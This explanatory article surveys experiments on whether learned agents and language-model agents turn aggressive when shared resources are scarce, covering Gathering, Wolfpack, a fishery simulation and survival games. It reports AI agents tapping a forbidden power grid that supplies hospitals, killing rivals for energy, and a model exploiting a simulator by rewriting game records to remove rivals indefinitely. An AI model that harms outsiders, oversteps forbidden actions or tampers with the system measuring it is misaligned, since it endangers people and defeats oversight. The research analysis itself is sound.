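# Scarcity and aggression among learned agents that share resources

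## Shared resources, learned agents, and the meaning of scarcity and aggression

Researchers in artificial intelligence use simulations to study what happens when several agents share a limited resource. An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, and the resource may be apples on a map, fish in a lake or places on a server. The programs are learned agents, which means that their behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Some simulations model human problems such as overfishing. Others are about AI systems themselves, because programs acting for different owners may have to share computing services or charging points.

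Much of this work goes back to the question of whether agents that are rewarded only for collecting, never for harming, learn to attack one another when there is less to collect. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied this with a small game in which two players gather apples and can each fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. Firing the beam earns no reward, so any use the players learn to make of it must come from competition over the apples.

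Since then, other groups have asked similar questions about language models, in scenarios about hunger, fishing or crowded servers instead of apples. Their results are hard to compare because the studies use different kinds of agents, and "scarcity" and "aggression" mean something different in almost every set-up.

### Two kinds of agent

The players in the apple game learn by trial and error. Each sees a coloured window of the map around it and has eight possible actions: four steps, two turns, firing the beam and standing still. At first it acts at random. The method by which it improves is deep Q-learning. For every action a in an observed situation s, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of all the reward that will follow if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

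Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number α sets the size of the correction. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, the default in the apple game, an apple a hundred steps away is worth a little more than a third of an apple now. There are far too many situations to list in a table, so a neural network computes the estimates, which is why the method is called "deep".

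The term with γ passes value back from situations where reward is near to the actions that led there. An action that earns nothing itself can therefore get a high estimate if apples tend to follow it. An agent could learn to attack with the beam only in this way.

Two such learners share a map, but neither has a built-in model of the other as a learner. Leibo and colleagues let each agent treat its rival as part of the environment, so to each agent, the rival's learning appears as a slow change in the environment. The agents do not reason about each other's reasoning, so it makes little sense to explain what they do to each other as threats or grudges.

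A language model gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of text. To have it play a game, a researcher describes the game in a prompt and reads the choice from the model's reply. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used this method to simulate a fishery with five agents. Each prompt contains the rules of the lake, a price of a thousand dollars per ton, and a goal to "optimize his income in the long run over many months". No reward signal adjusts the model while it plays. An agent carries information from one month to the next through a written memory, which is included in the next prompt.

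Other prompts contain no goal. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) told their agents which actions they could take and how much energy each one used, that they would die when their energy ran out, and that they could "attack and kill" other agents to get those agents' energy. The prompt did not instruct the agents to stay alive.

This difference changes what an experiment on scarcity can show. Leibo and colleagues trained their players for 40 million steps at each level of apple supply, so the shortage was present while the behaviour formed. A language model's behaviour has already formed before the simulation starts, from what people have written about fishing, hunger and fighting, so a shortage in the simulation can only affect which parts of that behaviour appear. The wording is therefore part of the experiment, because a model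 that attacks may be responding to the lack of energy or to the word "kill". A researcher has to vary both to tell which.

A few experiments fall between the two kinds. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) uses seven small language models that are never given any rules. Each model receives a string of digits showing how many agents tried to use a resource in recent rounds. It predicts the next digit, and outside code converts that prediction into a probability that the agent will try to use the resource. In some versions, each agent also has a number that changes with experience, which is a very simple form of learning from reward.

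### Social dilemmas, in one move and in many

Agents that only want apples can still harm each other, and game theory usually treats such situations as social dilemmas. *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) defines a social dilemma as a situation of interdependent decisions in which individual rationality can lead to poor outcomes for the group.

The simplest version has two players who each choose once, either to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs describe it. R is the reward each player gets if both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Leibo and colleagues give as an example, the numbers are these, with the row player's payoff first:

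| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

So R is 3, P is 1, S is 0 and T is 4. A game of this form is a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

1. R > P: both players do better by cooperating than by defecting together.
2. R > S: cooperating together is better than being the only one to cooperate.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
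4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The fourth condition gives players a reason to defect. If T is above R, a player gains by defecting against a partner who cooperates, which game theorists call greed. If P is above S, a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too, which they call fear. Neither word refers to a psychological state. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organizations, expressly limits them to differences between payoffs, which is also the only sense that suits a program. It measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S, and both equal 1 in the example above. Among other games, Chicken contains only greed and Stag Hunt only fear.

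A single choice between two options doesn't capture what sharing a fishery or an orchard is like. Real dilemmas unfold over time, people can partly see what others are starting to do, and they can cooperate to varying degrees. The apple game, for example, has no "defect" action. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to policies instead of single moves. A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. They called the result a sequential social dilemma.

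Its definition has three ingredients: a game played over many steps, a set of policies that count as cooperative, and a separate set that count as defecting. One takes a policy from each set and plays them in all combinations. Each player's payoff is its expected total reward over the whole run, with later rewards discounted:

V = E [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Two cooperative policies yield R, two defecting policies yield P, and a mixed pair yields S and T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these four numbers meet the four conditions from some starting positions.

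The researcher still has to decide which policies count as cooperation and which as defection. Leibo and colleagues suggest choosing a measurable behaviour and setting two thresholds on it. In the apple game, the behaviour is how often a policy fires the beam. Policies below the lower threshold are classed as cooperative, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither. The researcher's choice of behaviour would differ in another game. The simulated fishery has no beam, so the natural way to defect there is to catch too many fish. "Defection" can therefore mean either shooting at a neighbour or overfishing, and a claim about the effect of scarcity on defection could be about either.

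### Common-pool resources

Fish, groundwater and pasture are common-pool resources. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) define these by two properties. It is difficult or impossible to keep others from using the resource, and each unit one user takes is no longer there for the rest.

A renewable resource has a stock, which is the amount that exists now, such as the fish in a lake, and a flow, which is the amount that grows in each period. Users can live off the flow, but its size depends on the stock, so taking too much today reduces what grows later. A user who takes an extra unit keeps all of it, while all users share the loss of future growth.

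*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a herdsman who receives the whole gain from each animal he adds to a shared pasture but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everybody else. Hardin concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." In modern terms, taking more is the better choice for each user whatever the others do. A single user who foresees the ruin cannot prevent it by holding back alone.

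The prediction is too strong as a description of people. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, and others documented communities that organised themselves to manage shared resources such as irrigation systems and fisheries, and Perolat and colleagues accept from this literature that human groups often do so. Hardin himself later wrote, in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, that an "unmanaged" commons inevitably ends in ruin. That condition leaves open what a group needs in order to manage a commons. People bargain, make rules and appeal to officials. The apple-gathering agents can do none of this, but the agents in the fishery of Piatti and colleagues hold a discussion every month.

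### Scarcity that researchers impose and scarcity that agents make

A resource is scarce when there is less of it than the agents need or could use. Scarcity can arise in two ways, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about cause and effect.

Imposed scarcity is a shortage that the experimenter sets. Leibo and colleagues lengthened the time an apple takes to reappear. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which language-model agents do jobs to earn energy, reduced the jobs on offer from 12 to 6 per round. Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side in their harshest test, with 20 units of energy each and no food. An experimenter can also raise the need without changing the supply. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, increased the amount of food each agent uses per turn.

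Self-made scarcity is a shortage that the agents cause by taking more than regrows. The lake of Piatti and colleagues is the clearest case, although it starts with no shortage. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish and starts full, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that maximum. If the five agents take 10 tons each, 50 remain and grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tons instead, 40 remain and grow to 80. The same catch in the second month leaves 20, which grow to 40, so in the third month there is not enough for every agent to take 12 tons. Because the overfishing came before the shortage, the shortage can explain at most what the agents do next.

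In Leibo and colleagues' game, by contrast, each apple reappears a fixed time after a player picks it, however many the players have already taken. Apples can be scarce, in that a player may wait a long time for the next one, but picking them doesn't reduce the future supply, so restraint would not make more apples available later. In Perolat and colleagues' later apple game, regrowth depends on how many apples remain nearby and stops where none are left, so players can cause a shortage by picking too many.

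Other resources have a flow but no stock. A server that handles two jobs per round can handle two in the next round as well, no matter how many requests it turned away. For these resources, the useful number is the capacity-to-population ratio, which is the number of units available in a round divided by the number of agents that may ask for one. Johnson varied this ratio by giving seven agents a resource with between one and six places. With two places, the ratio is about 0.29.

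Labels such as "low pressure" can mislead, so a similar calculation is worth doing for other experiments. In Pasichnyk's main series of runs, eight food sites each produce three units per turn, 24 in total. In the mildest setting, sixteen agents use two units each per turn and so need 32. Once the initial stores are gone, that setting can support only 12 agents, and the harshest, at seven units per agent, can support only three. Food is therefore scarce in all of the runs, to different degrees. The apple game has no minimum food requirement, because its players do not starve and a slow supply only lowers their scores.

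Agents may also behave as if a resource were short when it is not. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 language-model agents one job each, four rounds to finish it, and two servers. One server could handle two jobs per round. The other was down for two rounds and could then handle six per round, though the status report still listed it as unavailable. The servers therefore had room for 20 jobs in total, so any job that missed its deadline did so because the agents did not find the capacity or did not spread out over it. Someone who counted only the failures would see a result much like scarcity.

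### Aggression and what resembles it

In these experiments, aggression means an action that harms or removes another agent. Depending on the experiment, the count includes beam shots, attacks, or thefts of energy. The term describes an action's effect and doesn't imply intention, which would be hard to establish for a language model and probably meaningless for a small Q-learning network.

An agent overuses a resource when it takes more than can regrow. Unlike aggression, overuse need not involve any action directed at another agent, because it harms the others by depleting the resource. Piatti and colleagues left out any means of attack, so aggression cannot occur in their fishery, even if overuse ruins it. "Overload" is a better word than "overuse" for a crowded server, because excess demand wastes a round without reducing the capacity of the next one.

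Exclusion means keeping others away from part of the resource over time. An agent may exclude its rivals through aggression, by hitting them whenever they come near, but a wall with one narrow gap can have much the same effect. Once rivals have learned to stay away, exclusion can continue without any attacks, so a count of attacks would miss it.

Finally, punishment is harm done in response to a breach of some rule. Its effect on the target may be identical to that of an unprovoked attack, but punishment depends on a breach having occurred.

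An agent that fires the beam at nobody harms no one, so the shot is not aggression under the definition. Leibo and colleagues would still have counted it, because their measure is the number of beam actions, whether or not they hit, divided by the time during which both players were in the game. This measures a tendency to fire, part of which can be noise. During training, players choose at random at least one time in ten, and with eight actions available, even a policy that never favours the beam will fire it about once in 80 steps. A hit does not always do damage either, because it takes two hits to remove a player in this game.

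Perolat and colleagues measured the effect of beam hits. Their "peace" score is the average number of agents in play at each step, excluding those serving a time-out after a hit. With 12 agents and an episode of 1,000 steps, a single hit removes the target for 25 steps and lowers the score from 12 to 11.975. A miss does not change the score. Two groups of agents could fire equally often and get quite different peace scores if one aims better, so the peace score and the rate of firing are not interchangeable.

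It is harder to interpret an agent's decision to fire at another that is overharvesting. In some laboratory games, human players can pay a fee to fine one another, which is naturally seen as punishing the greedy. Perolat and colleagues replaced the fine with the time-out beam because the beam acts within the game and not just on the scores. Using the beam also takes the shooter time to chase and aim. But a rival hit by the beam takes no apples for 25 steps, which is reason enough to fire at anyone nearby, greedy or not.

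The game's design makes punishment in the full sense unlikely, because a policy acts on the agent's current view, in which all the other players appear in the same red. If one of them strips a patch bare and walks off, nothing identifies it as the culprit afterwards. An agent could still respond to overharvesting as it happens. One could test for this by comparing shots at rivals who are taking the last apple of a patch with shots at rivals who are picking from a full one. Even a difference would leave some doubt, because the last apple is also the one most worth defending. Without such evidence, a shot counts as aggression, even if it helps preserve the orchard.

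Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, devised a case that fits none of these terms. Four language-model agents need power to survive for 13 turns. They can draw on a shared battery, give each other power, or tap a forbidden grid, and the prompt contains a warning that this grid supplies human hospitals and homes. Tapping it injures no rival and leaves more in the battery for the others. The harm falls on people outside the game, who cannot respond. This is serious misconduct within the story, but it is better classed as harm to third parties than as aggression among agents that compete for a resource.

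The experiments that allow attacks also differ in whether the attacker gains anything directly. In both apple games, the beam earns nothing by itself. In Pasichnyk's grid world, the attacker loses a token and does damage. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, an agent that kills another gets its victim's energy, so killing is itself a way to collect energy. When there is no food at all, killing and receiving gifts are the only ways left to get it.

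### The main experiments compared

| Experiment | Type of agent | Kind of scarcity | Is attack possible? | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | Deep Q-learning, 2 players | Imposed: apples reappear after a fixed delay | Yes, with a beam that earns nothing | Beam actions, hit or miss |
| Perolat and colleagues | Deep Q-learning, up to 12 players | Self-made: apples stop regrowing where none are left | Yes, with a beam that earns nothing | Apples collected, equality, sustainability, time free of time-outs |
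| Piatti and colleagues | Language models, 5 per group | Self-made: the resource starts full | No | Months survived, catches above the sustainable level |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Language models, 2 in the harshest test | Imposed: no food | Yes, and the attacker gets the victim's energy | Attacks and gifts of energy |
| Pasichnyk | Language model, 16 agents | Imposed: need rises while supply stays fixed | Yes, at the cost of a token | Attacks, trades, survivors |
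| Mohammadi and Yavari | Language models, 4 agents | Imposed: three levels of power | Not on rivals; a forbidden grid harms outsiders | Uses of the grid, transfers of power |
| Johnson | Small language models, some with learning from reward, 7 agents | Imposed: one to six places per round | No | Overload, when demand exceeds capacity |
| Ezaki and colleagues | Language models, 16 agents | Imposed: limited places per round, with an outdated report | No | Missed deadlines, unused capacity |

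## The Gathering game: when removing a rival pays

Leibo and colleagues named their apple game Gathering. Each apple is worth one point and grows back N_apple frames (game steps) after a player picks it. A player's beam travels in a straight line, and a rival hit twice leaves the map for N_tagged frames. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the 40 million training steps at each setting make up about 40,000 episodes.

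Leibo and colleagues varied two parameters between training runs. A larger N_apple makes apples scarcer, and a larger N_tagged, the removal time they called the "conflict cost", keeps a player out of the game for longer.

### What the players learned

Players fired the beam more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. The differences between settings appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed how often a player fired, it almost always raised the rate.

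The early start makes sense given how these agents learn. An untrained agent chooses among its eight actions at random, so it fires on about one step in eight, or some 125 times per episode. Some of those shots hit by accident, and the agent can learn what tends to follow a hit long before it can aim.

*Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a 2017 summary for general readers by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, attributes the extra tagging to the time it gives the attacker alone with the apples. That time helps the attacker only if it would have collected fewer apples with the rival present.

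The paper gives two different accounts of when aggression emerges. According to one passage, either scarcity or a long removal time is enough to produce highly aggressive policies. According to another, aggression emerges when the two are combined. The difference matters for any claim that scarcity alone leads to conflict, so it helps to work out what an attack is worth.

### When an attack pays: an illustration

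The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the paper. Suppose that L apples grow back per step on the whole map, and that one player can pick at most c apples per step. Two players who leave each other alone each get half the supply, or c if half the supply is more than they can pick. To attack, a player spends k steps aiming and collects nothing in that time. The rival is then gone for N steps, and the attacker has the map to itself. A fight may also have a fixed cost F, whatever the supply. The net gain from one attack is

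Net gain = N [ min(c, L) − min(c, L/2) ] − k min(c, L/2) − F

The bracket is the difference between what the player picks per step alone and what it picks when sharing. The second term is the harvest that it gives up while aiming. With c = 0.2, N = 25 and k = 5, the results are as follows:

| Apples per step (L) | Picked per step when sharing | Picked per step when alone | Net gain if F = 0 | Net gain if F = 0.5 |
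|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

At 0.5 apples per step, both players already pick as fast as they can. Removing the rival frees apples that the attacker has no time to collect, so the attack only wastes five steps. Leibo and colleagues likewise found that players did not learn to attack in the richest settings, where apples grew back faster than one player could gather them.

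As the supply of apples falls, the rival's share becomes worth taking. The gain is largest at 0.2 apples per step, which is exactly what one player can pick alone. Below that rate, an attacker still gets every apple, but there are fewer of them. At 0.02 apples per step, an attacker who has the map alone for 25 steps gets a quarter of an apple more than by sharing.

Whether such a small gain is worth a fight depends on F. Gathering has no penalty for firing, so F is zero and an attack is worthwhile whenever supply is low, provided the rival is removed for longer than it takes to aim. If F were a fixed penalty of half an apple, an attack would be worthwhile only when the supply was between 0.05 and 0.3 apples per step. Fighting would then bring the largest net gain at moderate scarcity and a net loss when apples were very scarce or plentiful. Biologists have made a similar argument about when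 an animal benefits from defending a territory. The steady rise in beam use with scarcity may therefore be partly due to the lack of a penalty for firing, and a game that penalized each shot could produce a different curve.

The formula also shows that "conflict cost" is a misleading name for the removal time, N. In Gathering, a longer removal hurts the player that gets hit but increases the attacker's gain from a successful attack. At 0.2 apples per step, an attack that removes the rival for 5 steps just breaks even, one that removes it for 25 steps gains 2.0, and one that removes it for 50 steps gains 4.5. The result is therefore not evidence that agents fight more when fighting does them more harm.

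On this reasoning, scarcity and removal time lead to aggression only together. Removing a rival gains nothing when apples are plentiful, even if the removal is long, and it isn't worthwhile when the removal is very short, even if apples are scarce. This favours the paper's second description, in which aggression comes from the combination.

### Changing the agents instead of the orchard

Leibo and colleagues also kept the game the same and varied how much a learner discounts future reward, how much past experience it stores for training, and how large its neural network is.

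Agents that discounted the future less attacked more. According to the paper, this is because tagging brings no immediate reward and helps only later, by making apples easier to collect. With the invented numbers and a supply of 0.3 apples per step, an attack gains 0.5 without discounting. It still gains about 0.3 if each step counts for 0.99 of the one before, but loses about 0.3 if each counts for only 0.9, because the five lost steps come first and the later benefits are discounted more.

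This is the reverse of a familiar idea in game theory, where patience usually helps cooperation because a patient player has more to lose from later retaliation. The Gathering players do not model how their rival will respond to being shot, so patience mainly makes a delayed benefit count for more.

Storing more experience had the opposite effect. A deep Q-learning agent keeps a stock of recent steps, called a replay buffer or batch, and learns from random samples of it. Agents with a buffer of a million steps fired less than those with the default 100,000. Leibo and colleagues suggest that more experience of the rival helps a player dodge more than it helps the player aim, so attacks become less rewarding.

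A larger stock may also reduce beam use by making aiming harder to learn, even if no agent gets better at dodging. Because the rival is learning too, old entries in the stock show behaviour it has since changed. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* that such outdated experience can confuse learners and hold back their training. Beam use alone cannot distinguish this explanation from better dodging, but the share of shots that hit could help.

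### Larger networks and the Wolfpack game

The standard agent in these experiments had a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. When Leibo and colleagues compared two network sizes, agents with the larger network used the beam more in Gathering. According to their general summary, this held at every level of scarcity they tried. More capable agents are not always more aggressive, however, as a second game in the same paper shows.

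In Wolfpack, two learning agents play wolves that chase a prey. When one of them touches the prey, every wolf within the capture radius gets a reward. A wolf that captures the prey alone gets r_lone, and if both wolves are nearby, each gets r_team. The team reward is higher because, in the game's story, two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. The selfish behaviour is to hunt alone, which the researchers measured as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. The score is 1 if every capture was a lone one and 0 if both wolves were always present.

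A larger team reward or a wider capture radius led to more hunting together. In some runs the wolves met first and then moved towards the prey as a pair, and in others one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for its partner. More patient agents hunted alone more, and agents with a larger stock of experience hunted alone less. These two changes had similar effects in Gathering. Agents with larger networks hunted alone less, although they had attacked more in Gathering.

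Leibo and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that, in both games, larger networks used their extra capacity for the behaviour that was harder to learn. In Gathering, a player can pick apples while paying little attention to the other player. To attack, it has to track a moving rival, line up with it and hit it twice, which takes a more complicated rule and hence a larger network. In Wolfpack, cooperation is more complicated, because a lone wolf only needs to follow the prey, while a team hunter also has to account for its partner's position.

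*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) supports one half of this explanation, that apple picking hardly depends on what the other player does. It compares agents playing with the partner they had trained with and with a stranger from another, identical training run. In a first-person version of Gathering, the average reward was 147.34 with familiar partners and 146.89 with strangers, a loss of 0.3 per cent. In a laser-tag game on a small map, the loss was 34.2 per cent. According to the paper, the loss in Gathering was probably small because the game requires no coordination. The test did not vary network size, so it doesn't show that attacking needs a larger network.

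The explanation for the reversal came after the results, and it rests on two games and two network sizes. One could test it by making the attack easier without changing its payoff, for instance with a wider beam. If larger networks attack more only because aiming is difficult, the gap between small and large networks should then shrink. The finding gives no reason to expect capable agents to be generally more aggressive or more cooperative.

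### From learned behaviour to a payoff matrix

A game is a social dilemma only if selfish play benefits each agent but leaves the pair worse off, so more shooting was not enough to show that Gathering is one. To test whether it was, Leibo and colleagues estimated the four payoffs R, P, S and T from actual play.

1. They took policies trained with plentiful apples and short removal times as the cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removal times as the defectors.
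2. They drew a cooperator and a defector for each of the two player positions.
3. They let these policies play each other in Gathering for one episode and entered the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table.
4. They repeated this with new draws until the averages in the cells settled down.
5. They did the whole exercise for each combination of apple regrowth and removal time, and checked whether the resulting numbers met the conditions for a social dilemma.

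Not every combination produced a dilemma. Most of the dilemmas that did appear were Prisoner's Dilemmas, which involve both greed and fear. Greed comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. Fear comes from the risk of never firing when the rival is aggressive, because a peaceful player in that position gets no time alone with the apples, while two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some.

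The invented numbers can be extended to show this structure. Take 0.2 apples per step, free shots, and a round of 30 steps, of which 5 go to aiming and 25 to the removal. Assume also that a target still picks its usual half-share while the attacker is aiming, and that when both attack, each wins half of the fights. The apples per round are then:

| | Other is peaceful | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
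| **Peaceful** | 3.0, 3.0 | 0.5, 5.0 |
| **Attacks** | 5.0, 0.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Attacking raises a player's harvest by 2.0 apples whether the rival is peaceful (from 3.0 to 5.0) or aggressive (from 0.5 to 2.5). Although the attacks are frequent, they do little damage to the pair. When both players attack, each harvests only half an apple less than when both are peaceful, because whoever remains on the map can pick everything that grows.

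With 0.5 apples per step, the same assumptions give each player 6.0 if both stay peaceful, while a player that attacks a peaceful rival gets 5.0. Plenty therefore removes the greed motive and makes mutual peace stable in this example. The fear motive remains, because a player that expects an attack gets 1.0 if it stays peaceful and 2.5 if it fights.

Leibo and colleagues found a wider range of games in Wolfpack than in Gathering, with Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken arising depending on the capture radius and the team reward. Gathering and Wolfpack can thus have the same kind of payoff matrix even though network size has opposite effects in them. A payoff matrix shows what each behaviour earns once an agent has mastered it, but not how hard it is to master. This was the paper's main argument for studying dilemmas as games with many steps, and the result on scarcity was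 only one part of it.

### What beam use leaves open

Agents clearly fired the beam more when resources were scarcer, but counting beam use makes it hard to tell how much of the extra firing was competition.

Scarcity gives players more idle time. While they wait for apples to grow back, they can stand still, wander or fire. Firing carries no penalty and has no recovery time, so even a slight advantage, or a small error in the network's estimates, can make it the preferred action. In the formula, the term for aiming is then close to zero. Some of the extra shots in poor orchards may therefore occur only because players there have time to fire them. Scarcity still changes behaviour in these cases, but it does so by reducing what a player gives up to attack, not by raising the reward for attacking.

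The measure includes misses, which matters most when comparing network sizes, because better aim could increase removals even if the number of shots stayed the same or fell.

The rate is also hard to compare across removal times. Its denominator leaves out the time when a player is off the map, but the paper does not specify whether shots fired in the rival's absence count. If they do, a player that fires on one step in ten throughout a 1,000-step episode has a rate of 0.1 when its rival is always present, and 0.2 when the rival is removed for half the episode. Longer removals would then raise the rate even if the player's behaviour stayed the same.

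Two findings suggest that the firing was not mostly idle. Players fired more when removal lasted longer, which idle time alone would not explain, although the possible counting problem weakens this evidence. The payoff matrices are stronger evidence because, in most of the dilemmas, the policies from poor orchards earned more against peaceful players than peaceful players earned against each other. Shots that never hit anyone would not have raised those earnings.

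A control experiment could measure how much of the firing is idle by training agents at each level of apple supply with a beam that has no effect. If these agents fired more as apples became scarcer, the increase would be due to spare time. Only the additional increase among agents with a working beam would be due to competition.

The payoff matrices have a weakness of their own. Leibo and colleagues sorted policies by where they had trained, although their own definition suggests sorting them by how often they fired. Policies from a rich orchard and a poor one differ in more than aggression. Those from a rich orchard have little experience of waiting for apples to grow back, and little practice at dodging, since their training partners seldom fired. This lack of practice may partly explain a low score for the "cooperator" against the "defector". A peaceful player that had trained beside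 an aggressive one might do much better, which would reduce the fear in the matrix and perhaps the greed.

### The same orchard with different rewards

Wang and colleagues found a way around this problem in 2018. They kept the environment fixed, with apples growing back after 40 frames and two hits removing a player for 20, and produced cooperative and defecting policies by changing the reward. Each agent i trained on

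r′ᵢ = rᵢ + a · rⱼ

where rᵢ is its own reward, rⱼ is the other player's, and a is a number that they called the agent's attitude. With a at 0, only the agent's own apples count. With a at 0.5, every apple that the other player picks is worth half a point. Wang and colleagues used the first kind of policy as the defector and the second as the cooperator. They then mixed the two in different proportions to get policies in between.

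When these policies played against one another, the payoffs followed the pattern of a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent earned more by being less cooperative towards a given opponent, but the two earned more in total when both were cooperative. The dilemma in Gathering therefore does not come only from comparing agents trained in different environments.

Wang and colleagues report that the main clue to a player's cooperativeness in this game was how often it fired its beam. The two kinds of policy must therefore have differed in beam use, although they faced the same supply of apples. Whether a shortage leads to attacks depends on what the agents are rewarded for. The result of Leibo and colleagues is about agents that get no reward from each other's apples.

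Wang and colleagues then built an agent that watches the last 50 states of the game, estimates how cooperative its opponent is, and adopts a slightly more cooperative policy. Two such agents reached full cooperation even when both started out aggressive. Reaching it took longer than in a companion game without a beam, because continuous fire from one agent led the other to switch to defecting as well. Against an opponent that kept changing its policy, the responsive agent earned more than one that always cooperated. The researchers designed these agents to reciprocate, so the result shows that mutual attack is not the only possible outcome at a given level of supply, but not what independent learners would do.

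### Later changes to the rules

The 2017 agents are now mainly of historical interest as examples of what AI can do. Their standard network has about 34,000 adjustable numbers, assuming fully connected layers, while today's language models have billions. Researchers still use Gathering but have often changed its rules, so the name no longer refers to one fixed game. In some versions, the players can permanently destroy the supply by picking too much.

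The outcome of a fight depends heavily on the details of the rules. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses a version of the game that originally let two players remove each other in the same step. Agents got stuck in a cycle of mutual removal and collected nothing, and the researchers dropped the rule that allowed it. Such a cycle makes mutual attack worth almost nothing in the payoff matrix. Fighting back would then be no better than being a victim, and the fear that Leibo and colleagues found would disappear.

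A related apple game in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) has a beam that reaches only three cells and needs four steps to recover after each use. A hit removes a player for 50 steps. The recovery time limits how often an idle player can fire, so shot counts would be less noisy than in Gathering. A badly timed shot also leaves the player unable to fire if a better target appears before the beam recovers.

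### When language models write the policies

Researchers have also studied Gathering with language models. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) builds on a method in which a language model writes a short computer program that chooses the moves, instead of choosing each move itself. A simulator runs the program, and the model uses the results to write an improved version. All agents on the map run the same program, but it can assign them different roles. The programs can read the complete state of the game, including every agent's position and how many hits it has taken, whereas the 2017 players saw only part of the map.

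The first experiments with this method, from March 2026, compared two kinds of feedback. In one condition, the model received only its previous program and the average reward per agent. In the other, it also received measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, each with a definition. Apples grew back after 25 steps in both conditions.

With reward as the only feedback, one program divided the map into vertical strips, one for each agent, and added an elaborate combat routine. An agent always fired if the shot would remove a rival straight ahead, and it would turn once to get such a shot. It also chased rivals that had already taken one hit, fired on anyone within two cells, and fled when one more hit would remove it. With the fuller feedback, a program assigned each part of the map to the agent that could reach it soonest, and no agent fired. This second program collected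 more, partly because it used no moves on fighting.

The combat routine is odd, because the prompt said clearly that every agent would run the same code. A program that shoots at copies of itself cannot raise the average reward by taking apples from them. At best it changes which copy gets the apples, and it loses the steps spent on aiming. The model may have included the routine because the prompt described the game as a social dilemma with rivals and a tagging beam, which is how people usually write about Gathering. Wording may also have influenced the peaceful program, because the feedback defined a higher peace score as less aggression, which gave the model a verbal hint as well as the numbers. Both programs are single examples from representative runs, so they don't establish how often a model writes code that attacks.

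In the same experiments, the researchers asked a language model for programs that exploit the simulator. It found that a program could alter the game's records, for instance by setting a rival's removal time to infinity. The model was following a request, so this isn't evidence that it tends to attack. But an agent with that kind of access could remove a rival in ways that a count of beam shots would miss.

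In the follow-up from May 2026, Gallego added a second language model that acted as a researcher. This model rewrote the first model's instructions, feedback and helper code, and kept the changes that raised a chosen score. In Gathering with four agents, the score was the total apples collected per step. The four runs started with scores between 0.03 and 2.42 and all ended between 2.47 and 2.52, with the agents sharing the apples almost equally.

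These results show little about when an agent benefits from attacking a rival. Gallego explains that because one program controls all the agents and is scored on how the whole group does, the conflict between individual and common interest becomes a coordination problem. In the payoff matrix, the program is comparing R, the payoff when everyone is at peace, with P, the payoff when everyone is at war. It cannot gain from T, the reward for attacking a peaceful rival, and R is higher than P almost by definition. Neither set of experiments varied how fast the apples grow back, so they don't test the effect of scarcity.

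T would return only if programs with different authors or instructions competed. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, set up such a competition in three simpler games, one of which involves a shared resource. They asked language models for strategies, giving either a selfish or a collective instruction, and turned the strategies into code. A simulated population of 512 users then tended to copy whichever combination of model and instruction had earned more. In larger groups, the selfish strategies came to dominate and the total payoff was low. Players in these games can only cooperate or defect, so they cannot remove a competitor. Running the same contest in Gathering, at several rates of regrowth, would show whether programs that attack also spread when apples are scarce.

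## Depletion, fighting and territory in the commons game

Picking an apple in Gathering never reduces the later supply, so the players could fight over a shortage but not cause one. Perolat and colleagues changed this in their commons game, which later papers call Harvest. Twelve agents learn by the same method as the Gathering players and earn one point per apple. A single hit from the beam removes a rival for 25 steps. On the main map, one agent cannot pick all the apples alone, but several harvesting at once easily can.

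### How the apples regrow

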